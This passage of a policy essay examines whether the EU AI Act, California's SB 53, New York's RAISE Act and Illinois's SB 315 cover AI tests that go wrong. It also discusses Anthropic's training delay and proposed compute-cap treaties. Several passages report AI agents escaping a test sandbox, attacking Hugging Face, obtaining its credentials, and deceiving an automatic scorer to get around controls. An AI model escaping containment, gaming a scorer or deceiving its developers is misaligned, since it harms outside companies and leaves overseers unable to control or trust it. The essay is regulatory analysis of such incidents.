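The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The Commission must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and must hear the company's reply to the preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce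 or increase the fine.

The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation of its model. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web pointed out that refusing an information request is itself an offence. So a company that thinks the Act does not cover its tests would still take a risk by refusing to answer.

The power to recall a model would have achieved little in OpenAI's case, because the research model was never on the market and OpenAI had stopped using it by 25 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a similar problem in an interview for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), which is that a company can say it has shut one model down and is using another. Pandit thinks regulators should clarify what they could require instead, perhaps including limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

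### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The legal dispute is about two exemptions in Article 2, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2 Scope*. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models that a company has built and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but adds that testing "in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion."

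Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service. The Act's preamble partly supports him, since it states that the law should not undermine research and development. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market. He said experts had not agreed on how far the AI Office can use its powers on a model that a company is still testing.

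An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The official's position is sensible as policy but hard to find in the text. Article 2(8) depends on what the company was doing and when, and does not mention the consequences. The sentence about real-world testing is the most promising support, because the agents did reach real companies. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That suggests a deliberate trial, which would fit a test that someone had connected to the internet on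 purpose better than one whose barrier failed.

The Commission has a stronger argument for models that a company sells. It told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risks runs "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a model was already on the EU market when a test went wrong, Article 2(8) would not seem to protect that test, because it covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. This could matter for GPT-5.6 Sol and some of the Claude models. It doesn't settle the case of a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell. Andrš (2026) uses that case in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* to ask whether the Act applies to models used only inside a company.

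Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, had already examined that question for Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems. He argues that the Act probably does cover most internal use, in three steps:

1. The Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying an AI system for the company's own use in the EU. The company does not have to sell it.
2. A model is only one part of an AI system. To do useful work inside a company, it usually needs software and tools around it, which make it part of a system.
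3. The preamble explains that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The duties for models then apply.

An internal system might also fall under the Act if staff in the EU use it or its output. To the objection that these systems exist for research, Pistillo replies that Article 2(6) exempts only *scientific* research, and that the Act treats research aimed at products separately. Since the Act defines neither, he borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and counts improving a production process in a pilot plant as product research. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study it would be scientific research, while using a model to make the next product train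 faster would be product research.

Pistillo admits that the analogy has weaknesses. Some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is enormous, so scale is a poor way to identify it. Purpose is not much better, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a company's next product.

His reading would address much of METR's concern about internal use. It would help less with testing, because he accepts that the Act arguably doesn't cover research and testing done before a company puts a system into service, even for internal use. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, so to bring it within the Act, the Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI was already using the research model for other work, or persuade a court that the escape itself changes the legal position.

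Even if the Commission wins that argument, the law would apply to such a test only after the barrier had failed. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses must follow containment rules before anything escapes. The nearest European equivalent to such rules is the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Pistillo notes that signatories promise to go ahead with developing or using a model only if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code also commits them to reassess the risks after a serious incident.

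Companies may also fail to file reports the law requires. Soares writes that, by Brussels' own admission, OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required about its models getting out of a test in May and interacting with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. If the Act required that report, it already covers some of what happens during testing, which counts against Scannell's reading. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and technical expertise to act immediately.

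### What California, New York and Illinois require

Pistillo contrasts the AI Act with California's SB 53, which expressly mentions internal use. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally.

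Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from internal use. This is close to what METR asked for. But the law holds each company to a framework that the company writes itself, and it sets no minimum standard for a sandbox.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents were mostly trying to deceive an automatic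 scorer, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require it to report the attack.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it found Hugging Face's credentials among its agents' files. OpenAI lost far more time in May and June, when staff saw warnings but did not connect them, and a reporting deadline can't start until someone recognises that there is an incident.

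Audits might help with that. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Their value will depend on what the auditors can see. When OpenAI invited outsiders in after the July attack, the agreement excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, which an auditor would most need to examine. Annual audits may also be too infrequent for a company that replaces its best model every few months.

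Developers also made voluntary testing agreements with the US government in May 2026. These let government experts examine a model directly, whereas California and New York rely mainly on what companies write about themselves. But a company that dislikes a result can stop cooperating. Government testers also have to contain the models they test, as AISI's incident showed.

### Anthropic's delay

With the law unsettled, much of the restraint before release has come from the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Asked about the proposal, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards.

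In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

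In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. The difference is probably due in part to Anthropic's smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay.

The delay's effect on the pace of AI development is therefore almost negligible. It could still be worth having if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix weaknesses that would otherwise carry over into the next training run, a benefit the forecast does not measure. The 14-day wait responds more directly to METR's concern about internal use. It gives staff time to test a model before it helps build its successor, one of the uses where a hidden fault could do the most harm. But Anthropic chose the length of the wait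 and can shorten it, and no competitor has to impose a similar wait.

### Proposals to halt development

Some people want governments to stop companies from building the most dangerous systems. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. It would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI. The halt would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe.

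California's law regulates training runs starting at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. MIRI's limit is much stricter and would forbid a run one-hundredth that size.

Enforcement would rely on keeping track of chips. The draft requires anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it in a facility that inspectors can monitor. Each H100 performs roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. In practice they would take longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A secret project that wanted to reach the limit sooner would need many more chips, which inspectors might find.

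The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a looser limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap the computation used to train any AI system at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and the computation used to run it at 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Aguirre wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of these qualities.

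Both proposals avoid the hardest problem with containment, which is that a barrier has to hold against an existing system, and nobody can be sure beforehand how capable that system is. A limit on computation applies before training, when no system exists that could escape.

### Objections and replies

A halt would delay any cures that more advanced AI might bring, and Wildavsky's complaint about forbidding trials fully applies to it. Supporters can reply that existing systems would remain available and still have many barely explored uses. They can also argue that no benefit justifies a serious risk of extinction. The extinction argument depends on the strength of the evidence for that risk, which is disputed. It would not justify a halt to prevent accidents like those of 2026, which better barriers and faster responses could have stopped.

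Competition is a serious objection to restraint by one company or country, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. A treaty that bound everyone would answer this objection, and the support for Amodei's essay suggests that some company leaders would prefer to slow down together. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist. A partial treaty might be worse than none if it held back only the countries that complied, though its members would have some power over countries outside it because few companies can make advanced chips.

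Enforcement would also become harder over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, then after ten years a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match what takes about 10<sup>27</sup> today, and MIRI's limit would allow models as capable as Aguirre's allows now. MIRI's ban on some research is meant to prevent this, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find a few people working on an idea. Governments could instead lower the limit regularly, but that would bring more and more ordinary computing under inspection.

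Finally, OpenAI and Christiano recommend that developers learn about more capable systems by building them in small steps, and a halt would prevent this. When the halt ended, developers might take a larger step than they otherwise would have, because chips and methods had improved during it. Supporters of a halt answer that researchers could keep studying existing models, which nobody fully understands, and build better containers. How much this would achieve depends on how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. Yudkowsky doubts that they carry over far. If he is right, the learning lost in a halt would be less valuable, but it would also be harder to say what researchers must discover before it is safe to start again.
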